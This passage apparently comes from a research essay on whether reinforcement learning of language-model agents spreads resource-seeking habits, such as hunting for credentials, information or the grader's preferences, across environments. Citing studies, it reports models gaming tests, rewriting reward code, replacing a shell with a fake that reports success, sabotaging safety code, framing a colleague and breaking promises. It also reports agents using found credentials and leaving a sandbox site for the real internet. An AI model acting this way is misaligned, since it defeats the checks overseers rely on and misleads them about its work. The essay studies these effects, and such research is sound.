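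Selection above the level of the episode can change this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent. In one of the paper's tests, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. A learner that maximises only its present reward should defect. Simple learning algorithms generally did as intended in tests of this kind, although Q-learning sometimes did not. Failures became much more common when the researchers added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The outer loop compared results over longer periods, so it could favour learners that gave up present reward for later reward.

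A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best scores is running a slow outer loop by hand. If each version had its own shared server, a version whose agents left good notes would score higher, so the developer might keep it even though writing the notes earned no reward in any single episode.

Krueger and colleagues also tested rotating learners through separate copies of the environment as a remedy, so that none stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from what it had done there earlier. In their simplest tests this removed the incentive to act for later benefit, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Using a fresh sandbox for every episode is similar. The remedy assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which is false if they share a server.

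Developers can also reward the writer on purpose. Zhang's survey describes PivoARL, which assigns credit across episodes around a decisive retry, and several methods that divide a team's reward among its agents. It leaves open how to credit an agent for sending a useful message. For this reason, Carlsmith distinguishes the unit people call an episode from the unit over which training actually gives a model a reason to optimise. Under a team reward or an outer loop, the unit over which the model has reason to optimise can be longer than the episode.

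### Credit for single steps

So far the only reward has been a final score, which is little help in judging any one step of a long attempt. Zhang cites a software setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Under GRPO, all of them would share a single advantage. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this way of assigning credit fails to identify the critical actions, and *PBSD* (2026) calls it a weak and noisy signal for search agents, whose turns differ greatly in what they contribute. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on the problem up to July 2026, and many of the methods for agents try to score individual turns.

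One of these methods, GiGPO, finds moments when different attempts were in the same state and compares what followed. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives GiGPO's advantage as GRPO's plus a second term for the step, with an adjustable weight. In the calendar example, all eight attempts share the starting state, so the first comparison is the same as before. Once the script exists, the four attempts that have it can be compared only with one another. Their average score is 0.75, so a success is now 0.25 above average instead of 0.5. The second term assigns the credit for having a script to the steps that produced it, and later steps get credit only for what they add.

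These comparisons are less reliable when few attempts pass through the same state, and *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* finds GiGPO sensitive to small or unbalanced groups. *TRCA* (2026) describes a related method, GraphGPO, that merges all the attempts into one graph of states and credits each move by its relation to successful endings. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blends episode-level and step-level credit for each decision according to how improbable the model's response was. This method had the highest average success among those compared in a simulated household and a simulated shop. The result suggests that finer credit helps models learn which steps matter, though it doesn't establish that the model sought more resources.

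Access is particularly hard to credit because the transcript may not show it. Two attempts can contain the same text even though only one sandbox has the permission the next command needs. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the outcome are sometimes not enough to determine even whether the action helped or hurt. A sound comparison requires restoring the full state just before the step, including the hidden parts, and continuing both with and without the step.

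Some step-level rewards also relax the condition that the agent must use what it gains. Zhang describes a method called IGPO, which credits turn t with the change in the estimated chance of success:

cₜ = log P(success | history through turn t) − log P(success | history through turn t − 1)

If finding a password raises the estimate from 25% to 75%, that turn immediately earns log 3, or about 1.1. If the agent never uses the password and the estimate falls back to 25%, a later turn loses 1.1. An algorithm that credits each turn with all the changes from that turn onwards will cancel the gain, but one that credits each turn only with its own change will still reinforce finding the password.

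The estimate comes from a learned verifier or from the language model itself, and either can be wrong. PURE, a method for scoring steps of reasoning, addresses a similar weakness. When rewards add up over steps, a model can learn to produce safe-looking steps that raise the total without making the answer more correct. An estimator that overrated access could likewise teach a model to collect permissions on tasks where they never help.

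## What can carry a habit from one environment to another?

The same weights determine a neural network's actions in both the code repository and the web shop, whereas a lookup table would have separate rows for each. When training makes one action more likely in one situation, it also shifts the probabilities of other actions in other situations, by amounts that nobody chose. These side effects could carry a habit between environments that don't share a world.

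### How one update reaches another environment

The size of a side effect follows from a short calculation. The gradient of an action's log-probability is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. Reinforcement learning moves the weights along the gradients of the actions the model took, in proportion to their advantages. The change in the weights is therefore

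Δθ = η Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ gᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, and i indexes the steps in the training episodes. Aᵢ is the advantage of step i, gᵢ is its gradient, and wᵢ is the weight of the step's environment in the training mix. The learning rate η is a small number that limits the size of each update.

Now take an action a′ in a situation h′ from some other environment, and call its gradient g′. To first order (that is, for a small enough update), its log-probability changes by g′ multiplied entry by entry with Δθ and summed:

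Δ log π(a′ | h′) ≈ η Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ (g′ · gᵢ)

The product g′ · gᵢ is the gradient overlap. It is positive if the weight changes that make the training action more likely also make a′ more likely, and negative if they make a′ less likely. In a lookup table, actions in different rows depend on different weights, so their overlap is zero and nothing carries over between them. The learning rate scales the whole sum without changing its sign. The environment's weight determines how much its episodes count, and the advantage is positive if the training action scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse.

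The sum also includes attempts that did not gain the resource. In the calendar example, the attempts that started editing straight away had an average advantage of −0.5. Making immediate editing less likely makes writing a script first more likely, so these attempts push the update in the same direction as the successful attempts that wrote a script first.

A toy example shows where overlap comes from. Suppose a model, when something blocks it, either looks for a credential or carries on without one. It adds up one weight for each feature of its situation and converts the total s into a probability of looking, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). All the weights start at zero, so the probability starts at 50% everywhere. A code repository has the features "shell", "refused request" and "Python files". A database environment has "shell", "refused request" and "tables", and a shop has "browser", "refused request"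 and "prices". A text-only mathematics problem has none of these features.

One update in the repository, with an advantage of +0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, raises each of the repository's three weights by 0.05. The probability of looking for a credential rises to 53.7% in the repository, 52.5% in the database environment and 51.2% in the shop, and stays at 50% for the mathematics problem. It rises more in the database environment than in the shop because the database environment shares two features with the repository and the shop shares only one.

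A language model learns its own features, so how much two inputs overlap depends on what it has already learned. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) describes the full set of overlaps as the network's notion of similarity, which can change during training. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found it fairly steady when they fine-tuned language models, meaning that the relative influence of one input on others stayed roughly the same. A pretrained model has read about passwords in many settings, so finding one in a repository and finding one in a shop could overlap somewhat, even if the two environments share no tools.

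*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's fuller version of the formula, which also tracks how the network turns its raw output scores into probabilities. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* points out that a model's predictions tend to move less the more certain it already is about what to do. Carried-over habits should therefore show up first in choices where the model was undecided. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from supervised training to GRPO.

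The formula is an approximation, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact remainder for a single plain gradient step on a piece of text. The remainder shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it is small for one small update. Over hundreds of updates, however, the gradients change, and so do their overlaps. Adam, a popular optimiser, also rescales each weight's update, so some weights count more than others in the overlap.

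### A mixture of environments

Suppose training includes three kinds of environment. In the 20% that are *locked*, looking for a credential often decides whether an attempt succeeds, and the step has an average advantage of +0.5. In the 70% that are *open*, everything the task needs is already accessible, so the step wastes a turn and its advantage averages −0.05. In the remaining 10%, which are *strict*, the scorer fails most attempts that look for credentials, and the step's advantage averages −0.5. The table leaves out the learning rate and counts only the credential step.

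| Environments | Weight × advantage | Overlap with a new environment | Contribution there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| Open | 0.7 × −0.05 = −0.035 | 0.1 | −0.0035 |
| Strict | 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Sum | +0.015 | | about +0.07 |

If the new environment overlapped equally with all three kinds (an overlap of 1 each), the update would push the habit up by 0.015. The averaging argument describes this case. The push is weak because the benefits and costs nearly cancel. The new environment in the table resembles the locked ones, so the push there is almost five times as strong. In an environment with an overlap of 0.1 with the locked kind and 0.8 with each of the other two, the push would be 0.01 − 0.068, or about −0.06. Training on a single mixture can thus make a model more likely to look for credentials in one unfamiliar environment and less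 likely in another.

These sums describe one update. Over further training, the model can learn to tell the three kinds of environment apart, since it reads the task before it acts. It may end up looking for credentials in nearly every locked environment and in hardly any open one. Its behaviour in a new environment then depends on which kind that environment resembles, so the average over the whole mixture is a poor predictor of it.

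The weights in the sum can also differ from the mixture a developer planned. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained one model on household, shopping and database tasks in equal shares. Over 1,000 steps, all the attempts had the same score in 62.9% of the groups, so the advantages in those groups were zero and added nothing to the sum. Suppose this happens to three quarters of the groups in the locked environments, because every attempt in them fails, and to no groups in the other environments. The locked contribution falls from +0.1 to +0.025, and with equal overlap the total falls from +0.015 to −0.06.

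Developers can correct for this. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a system that discards groups in which all attempts pass or all fail, and keeps generating until each source of tasks has filled its quota. Coding makes up 68% of the task mixture, aesthetic design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following long contexts 3%. A habit that helps in coding therefore starts with much more weight than one that helps only in another domain, even if it is useless outside coding.

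### Shared interfaces

The most visible thing that separate environments share is the interface through which the model acts. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes code training in which the model had the same three tools across more than 100,000 tasks: one ran shell commands, one replaced text in a file and one ended the attempt. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* likewise describes one standard interface for search, reading and writing files, editing code and running commands. A habit such as listing the files first produces nearly the same text in each of these sandboxes, so its gradients should overlap strongly across them.

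Environments outside code have less in common. Meituan's tool-use environments cover more than 20 domains. Each domain has its own set of over 60 tools, and every environment offers at least 20 of them. The tools in one domain may have no counterpart in another, but the form of a tool call stays the same. The model reads a list of descriptions, picks a name and fills in the arguments. This shared form could carry a habit like reading all the descriptions first, but it is less obvious that it could carry a preference for any particular tool.

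In the 2000s, the computer scientists George Konidaris and Andrew Barto distinguished features of a situation that belong to the agent from features that belong to the problem. A robot's sensor readings belong to the agent and mean the same thing in every task, while its coordinates on the map of one building belong to the problem. A skill learned from the agent's own features can work in a new building, but a skill learned from coordinates has to be relearned. The robot that goes to the bare wall where the hook used to be has learned from coordinates. If it had learned to approach whatever looks like a key, it might succeed in the new building.

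For a language model, shell error messages and the form of a tool call are almost features of the agent, while file names and prices belong to the problem. The comparison with a robot's body is imperfect, though, because a developer can replace the model's whole interface by changing the harness. Developers can therefore test how closely a habit depends on the interface in which the model learned it.

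Xiaomi trained a model in four small harnesses that differed in details such as tools and context handling, then tested it on coding tasks in three harnesses not used in training. The average success rate there rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed.

In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar for office-style work. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on material from one harness, OpenClaw, and its pass rate rose from 15.5% to 24.5% in Hermes, a harness absent from training. In a third harness, QwenPaw, training on OpenClaw material produced a gain of 10.0 points, slightly more than the 9.1 points from training on QwenPaw's own material. Adding the QwenPaw material to the OpenClaw material made no difference in Hermes.

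So what these models learned did not depend on the exact tools and prompts of one harness. But the tests kept the kind of work the same. If a model can repair code through unfamiliar tools, its skill carries over to a new interface, but this doesn't show that anything would carry over from code repair to shopping.

### Practice that harms other tasks

Liu and colleagues tested carry-over between very different environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and four text environments. WebShop is a simulated store, ALFWorld a household where the agent finds and moves objects, SciWorld a science laboratory, and Sokoban a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so the researchers first gave it 20 steps of training there. They then trained it in one environment at a time for 150 steps and tested it in the others,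 repeating each run with three random seeds. SciWorld was still too hard for this version of the model. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

Training in ALFWorld raised success there by 47.2 points and more than halved success in WebShop. The updates clearly affected the model's behavior in WebShop, though on balance for the worse. This fall requires overlap just as a rise would, because a lookup table trained in ALFWorld would have stayed at 34.4% in WebShop.

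A success rate alone can't show how the updates changed the model's behavior in the shop. If the score falls, the model may have lost a skill it had only just acquired in 20 steps. Or it may have brought along a habit, such as searching one location after another, that works in a house but wastes turns in a shop. In that case, the falling score would be a sign that the habit had carried over. Telling these apart would require looking at the model's actions as well as its score.

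Some evidence supports the idea that a new skill is fragile. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment after first training the model on example transcripts of ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. This version's success in WebShop fell only from 38.3% to 30.5% after training in ALFWorld, and only to 34.0% after training in Sokoban. Even so, training in any one of the four environments lowered success in each of the other three.

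The researchers concluded that surface similarity between environments matters less than how much information each observation in the training environment contains and how much planning its tasks need. SciWorld involves handling objects much as ALFWorld does, yet success in SciWorld fell less after training in Sokoban (from 18.0% to 13.0%) than after training in ALFWorld (to 10.0%). With only four environments, it is hard to separate the effects of these two properties from those of the other differences between Sokoban's box puzzles and ALFWorld's household tasks.

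To test the point about information, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes, such as a mention of a blue wall in a household description. The task, possible actions and scoring stayed the same. After ALFWorld training with these distractors, the first version of the model succeeded in 23.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.2% after training without them, and it did just as well in ALFWorld. Its success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.0% to 11.2%. After Sokoban training with distractors, it succeeded in 24.8% of WebShop tasks instead of 15.0%.

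In terms of overlap, distractors make incidental details unreliable. If the blue wall appears in both successes and failures, the changes to any weights that respond to it tend to cancel, and more of the lasting change falls on weights that respond to the task. Some of the results may have a simpler explanation, though. One distractor the researchers suggest for ALFWorld is a monitor displaying a random WebShop page, which would keep shop text in the training data. Distractors also mostly just limited the drop in performance. In 15 comparisons across the two versions of the model, only one environment ended above its starting level (ALFWorld, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% after practice in WebShop).

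Meituan did something comparable on a much larger scale, making tools fail or return partial results during training while keeping the tasks solvable. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* compares models trained with and without this noise on VitaBench, a test of tool use. Training with noise raised the score on a noisy version of the test from 13.3 to 20.5, but raised the score on the ordinary version only from 28.6 to 29.3. The model mainly got better at handling the kinds of problems it had encountered in training.

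Written reasoning may also be common to different environments. A model that thinks before it acts writes sentences such as "I should check what I have access to", which are much the same in a repository and in a shop. When Liu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and trained the second version of the model in ALFWorld, it succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. But the model trained without reasoning was also tested without it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on training. In Sokoban, the models trained on WebShop did better without step-by-step reasoning.

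### Practice that helps other tasks

Xiaomi's results with code suggest the opposite. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* found that training in about 120,000 code environments, three quarters of them built from real tasks and the rest from synthetic ones, improved performance outside coding. The report attributes these gains to "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

Several differences could explain why code practice helped MiMo-V2-Flash while household practice hurt Llama. MiMo-V2-Flash is larger, with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active at a time, while Llama has 8 billion. Its code tasks also varied far more than tasks in a simulated house. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work, much as the second version of Llama had trained on transcripts from three of its four environments.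 Xiaomi did not vary these factors separately, but Nvidia found that training Nemotron 3 Super on a single environment damaged it, which suggests that variety matters even for large models.

Wang and colleagues tested whether gradient overlap could predict the direction of carry-over in advance. In their main test, they trained a model only on WebShop for 500 steps and measured its reward in WebShop and three other environments every 25 steps. Each time, they also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from WebShop training episodes and the gradient from each test environment. Cosine similarity is the overlap after scaling both gradients to the same length. In the three other environments, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and improvement in reward was only 0.18.

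Comparing behaviour worked better. The researchers had another language model label each attempt with items from a list of 82 behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating an action that had just failed. The more similar an environment's labels were to WebShop's, the more the model tended to improve there (rank correlation 0.60). The correlation fell to 0.43 with broader categories. For example, WebShop and the database environment both involve "tool usage and formatting", but the model does different things under that heading in each.

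This doesn't refute the overlap formula, which concerns one small update and particular actions. The experiment compared a snapshot of the gradients with all the improvement since the first measurement, and scaling the gradients removed information about their size. The better WebShop figures for behaviour also call for some caution, because they rest on 57 measurements from only three other environments, and successive measurements of one model are not independent. It is also unclear why labels for good and bad behaviour should do so well together, since labels for good behaviour alone had a correlation of −0.52 with improvement and labels for bad behaviour alone had almost none.

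### Joint training and separate specialists

The overlap formula sums contributions from all environments, computed at the same network weights. That describes joint training, in which one network learns from a mixture of environments in each update. If looking for credentials is rewarded in locked environments and the habit spreads to open ones, training on the next episodes in open environments weakens it again in the same network.

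Many developers instead train specialist models and then combine them, often by distillation, as with Nemotron 3.5 Super. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate teacher models, here the specialists. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the student attempts the tasks itself, and the teacher for that domain scores every token. The token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1. By default, Xiaomi also adds an advantage based on the task's outcome.

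Distilling specialists instead of training jointly can reverse the result for a habit. Suppose one specialist is trained on each kind of environment (locked, open and strict) until the locked specialist takes the credential step 95% of the time and the other two take it 5% of the time. All three are then distilled into a student that starts at 50%, using only the teachers' judgements. Each teacher pushes the student equally hard, the locked specialist towards the step and the other two away from it. With equal overlap and the same shares as before, 20% of the training pushes the habit up and 80% pushes it down, whereas joint training on the same environments pushed it up slightly.

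The difference arises because the student learns how often a specialist takes a step, which need not reflect how much the step helped. The specialist for open environments stopped taking the credential step as completely as the specialist for strict ones, though the step had been only a tenth as harmful to it. The same effect can also favour a resource. A habit that helps slightly in one domain can become nearly universal in that domain's specialist, and the student then learns it as firmly as a habit that determines success on every task.

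Current developers use both methods, often in combination:

| Source | Reinforcement learning | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Separate teachers for domains such as search, coding, tool use and mathematics | Distillation into one student |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | Separate experts, with more than 20 tool-use domains mixed in each batch | Merging of the experts into one model |
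| Xiaomi, on MiMo-V2.6 | One run that mixes coding, tool use, design and other domains | Further distillation from several teachers |
| Wang and colleagues | One run that mixes three environments | None needed |

The averaging argument therefore depends on which environments contributed to the same updates. Meituan's training comes close to what the argument assumes, at least within tool use, and its developers tried to make all domains contribute comparably. But a habit that helps in tool use and not in mathematics isn't averaged across the two domains until the experts are merged. Between January and October 2026, Xiaomi moved from separate teachers to a mixed run, though it still distilled afterwards. Some of the later teachers had been trained on mixtures, and others on demonstrations in domains where scoring is difficult.

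Training on several environments together does not guarantee that learning some of them will help with the others. When Wang and colleagues added a fourth, harder environment called AppWorld to the mixture, a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned the household, shopping and database environments but stayed near zero on AppWorld. What it learned from the other three was not enough to get it started there, and when every attempt at a task fails, those attempts give GRPO no advantage to learn from.

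Distillation can also fail to transfer part of a teacher's behaviour. On a software repair benchmark, the student in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* improved from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to its best teacher's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it improved only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the best teacher scored 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best available teacher for that test was the student's earlier version.

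Zou and colleagues found that distillation had fewer side effects than direct training on example transcripts. Their distilled student kept about 80% of its teacher's improvement on a test of agentic work. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored close to the original model and 4.54 points above the teacher. Two models can therefore learn much the same behaviour from the same environments but differ in how much the training changes them on other tasks.

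## Is information a resource in every environment?

Information looks like the best candidate for a resource that is useful in every environment, because an agent that knows more can choose better, whether it is repairing code or comparing prices. But the word covers three different things. *Task facts* are about the current episode, such as which line of the calendar library is wrong. *Knowledge of the surroundings* is about how the tools work and where things are, such as which command runs the tests. *Knowledge of the scoring* is about what earns reward, such as whether hidden tests will run after the visible ones.

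| | Where it exists | What it costs | What the weights can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task facts | Repositories, shops and searches, but hardly at all in a text-only mathematics problem | Steps and tokens for reading, searching and testing | Only the habit of looking |
| Knowledge of the surroundings | Wherever there are tools | A look at the documentation, or a failed command | The habit, and also the facts if the same tools recur |
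| Knowledge of the scoring | Everywhere, though the agent can often only guess | Nothing if the prompt states it, otherwise a search or a long stretch of reasoning | The habit, and broad regularities such as "passing the tests pays" |

All three last only as long as the model's context does, but they differ in how much training can store. Knowing which line of the calendar library is wrong doesn't help in the next repository. Xiaomi's model, by contrast, had the same three tools throughout its code training, so it could learn them once and stop looking them up. A harness that keeps notes between episodes can also preserve knowledge without changing the weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and found that, when memory persisted from game to game, a model that had once exploited the scoring tended to do it again.

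A single discovery can combine all three. During early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a fault in Django, a web framework, used a Git command to read the official repair from the project's history. In another environment, it copied a finished implementation from a build folder. The repair was a task fact, and knowing that the history might contain it was knowledge of the surroundings. Copying it was worthwhile because the scorer checks what the code does, not how the model produced it. The developers then removed the histories that revealed repairs and the spare copies of finished code.

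### When looking pays

Suppose the fault in the calendar library could be in either of two functions, and the agent is 60% sure that it is in the first. The agent has time to rewrite only one of them, so if it acts at once, it succeeds with probability 0.6. A short script would show which function has the fault. If running the script used no turns, the agent's chance of success would be 1. If the script uses up turns and so lowers the chance of success by c, that chance is 1 − c, and running the script is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.4.

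The limit depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that is 95% sure can gain at most 0.05. The check's reliability also matters, because information has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the script points to the right function 80% of the time, an agent that follows it succeeds 80% of the time, and the check is worth 0.2. If the script is right only 55% of the time, the check is worth nothing, because the agent should stick to its first guess whatever the script shows.

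When c is 0.1, 90% of attempts that include a check succeed, compared with 60% of attempts without one. Training will therefore reinforce checking, just as it reinforced writing the test script.

Looking for more information can hurt the agent in a simulated shop whose prompt names the exact product, size and delivery address. The purchase takes five clicks and the harness allows six. The agent could learn something new from the reviews and the returns policy, but nothing that would change its next click. An attempt that opens both pages runs out of turns, so training discourages looking. Training in both environments could therefore teach the model to look in the repository and not in the shop, without making it more curious in general.

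Current models often don't use information that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested this by putting complete solutions into the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the models came across the solution in 79–81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the open model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in 97.5% of attempts but called that command in only 0.5%.

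Some of the other results are hard to explain if a model leaves such a file alone because it regards using it as cheating. A larger reasoning budget raised the share of discovered solutions that gpt-oss-120b used in Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%, and removing a dedicated file-editing tool roughly doubled the rate of use. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a model with a familiar tool applies it straight away instead of examining its surroundings. They also fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld and another on command-line tasks. In AppWorld, the copy trained there succeeded more often (44.2% against 34.5%) but called the solution command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Training on a narrow set of tasks can apparently lead a model to follow a routine instead of exploring. The fine-tuning used successful examples, though, not reinforcement learning.

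Games of hidden information give the averaging argument more support. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Minesweeper and a customer-service puzzle. In each group, the agent must uncover something within a limit of 6 to 21 turns. For each training task, they sampled many attempts and trained the model to prefer the one that succeeded in the fewest turns over a worse one. The model then did better on groups of tasks absent from its training. A secret word and a minefield have no facts in common, so the model must have carried over a way of proceeding. But looking for information is useful in all ten groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also look around in the shop, where looking is a waste. Choosing the shortest successful attempts also favours asking good questions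 over asking many.

### A measure that needs no shared states

Finding a password may matter in one environment and finding a price in another, so comparing them requires a quantity that doesn't refer to passwords or prices. One candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine its later states. If an agent has four commands and each leads to a different page, it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four commands produce the same "access denied" message, or if the next page is random regardless of the command, it has 0 bits. An agent in a repository and an agent in a shop can both have 2 bits, even though the two environments share no states.

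The original definition takes the highest value that any choice of action probabilities could achieve. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead use the value that an agent achieves with its actual policy:

E(π) = average over visited states s of I(a ; s* | s)

Here a is the agent's action in state s, and s* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a improves a prediction of s*. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state therefore scores zero there, even if it could have taken many others. For this reason, the researchers gave their agents many different goals so that their behaviour would vary.

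Counting states doesn't work for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position. Song and colleagues convert each observation and action into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They train two predictors to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys. One predictor gets only the current observation, while the other also gets the action. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action affected the later observation. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

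Across four models in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, estimated empowerment correlated closely with task reward on three of the four sites (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) and not at all on the fourth, a shop where the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. The correlation pooled over all the sites was only 0.39. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the correlation was 0.71, but in the retail half of that benchmark the weakest models had the highest empowerment. These models invented invalid tool calls, which produced a wide variety of error messages. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the simulated site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment but did not help with the tasks.

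The researchers also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. It received no reward for either step. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones (the approximation can go below zero). Here information gave the agent control, and the empowerment measure detected this without anyone specifying in advance that passwords matter.

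These results don't show that training makes agents seek empowerment. Song and colleagues compared finished models, and a more capable model will tend both to complete more tasks and to have more influence over its environment. Supporting the reinforcement claim would require showing that attempts that gained empowerment scored higher than other attempts at the same task. Even then, measuring empowerment in the same unit in two environments does not make their gradients overlap. An observer can express both a login and a filtered search in bits, but training changes the probability of typing a password or clicking a filter.

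### The one part that every environment has

A training environment may have no tools, files or hidden facts, but it must have a scorer, because without a score there is nothing to reinforce. Test suites and answer keys work differently, but in both cases the agent earns reward for whatever the scorer accepts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, and they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on this strategy more.

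However, knowledge of the scoring, like any other information, is a resource only where it helps the agent score higher. An agent that knows its answer to a mathematics problem will be compared with the correct one still has to solve the problem. This knowledge helps when the prompt is vague or when the scorer accepts something the developer did not intend. Exploiting such a flaw in the scorer is called reward hacking, and several groups have tested whether it generalizes.

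In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models on a series of exploitable tasks. In a small fraction of later attempts, the models rewrote the code that computed their reward, although they had not been trained to do so. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding environments from the company's real training. They told a model about three ways to cheat the tests, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and trained it in environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging safety-related code.

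Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated this experiment with four open models. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself was inconsistent. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5% of the time. These tests measure whether cheating changes a model's conduct in general, so they are weak evidence about its interest in new scorers.

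*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of cheating more directly. The models solved an arithmetic puzzle stored in two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and could edit both. Six of eight models never learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After further reinforcement learning, two of the six cheated in 80–90% of attempts.

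The researchers next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some tests visible and others hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before this training to 41% for one model, and from 3% to 38% for another. The second model had cheated on the puzzle by overwriting the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected outputs into their code. Penalising cheating during the puzzle training cut the second model's HumanEval cheating rate from 38% to 15%, so much of the increase came from the reward for cheating, not just from extra practice with code.

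Outside code, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations. At its best, it found more loopholes in two sets of invented regulations than models trained on those sets, by over 15 percentage points. This is evidence that the skill carries over, though a model can be good at finding loopholes without being inclined to look for them.

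### Cheating or seeking information

These models may have learned a habit of cheating that carries over to new environments, without learning to find out how they are scored.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) provides the best support for this reading. Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding environments without telling them about any exploits. The models found many, including replacing the sandbox's command shell with a dummy program that always reports success. In unfamiliar environments, both models cheated more than before training, but unevenly. In a maze task, they usually tried the first trick they thought of and stopped. They rarely searched the file system for the reward function, but when they did, they exploited it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks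 and only a slight drive to use them.

Højmark and colleagues' main experiment suggests the opposite. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who prefer one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies then write code shows how far the model follows the grader. Averaged over several such pairings, the difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat on unit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Choosing a style of code isn't cheating, so learned methods of tampering with tests can't explain the change.

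The same method showed that the behavior of OpenAI's o3 came to depend more on how the grader was described as training progressed, before its safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results come from one training run, tested mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers also supplied the model's beliefs about the grader, so the results show only that the model *uses* such beliefs.

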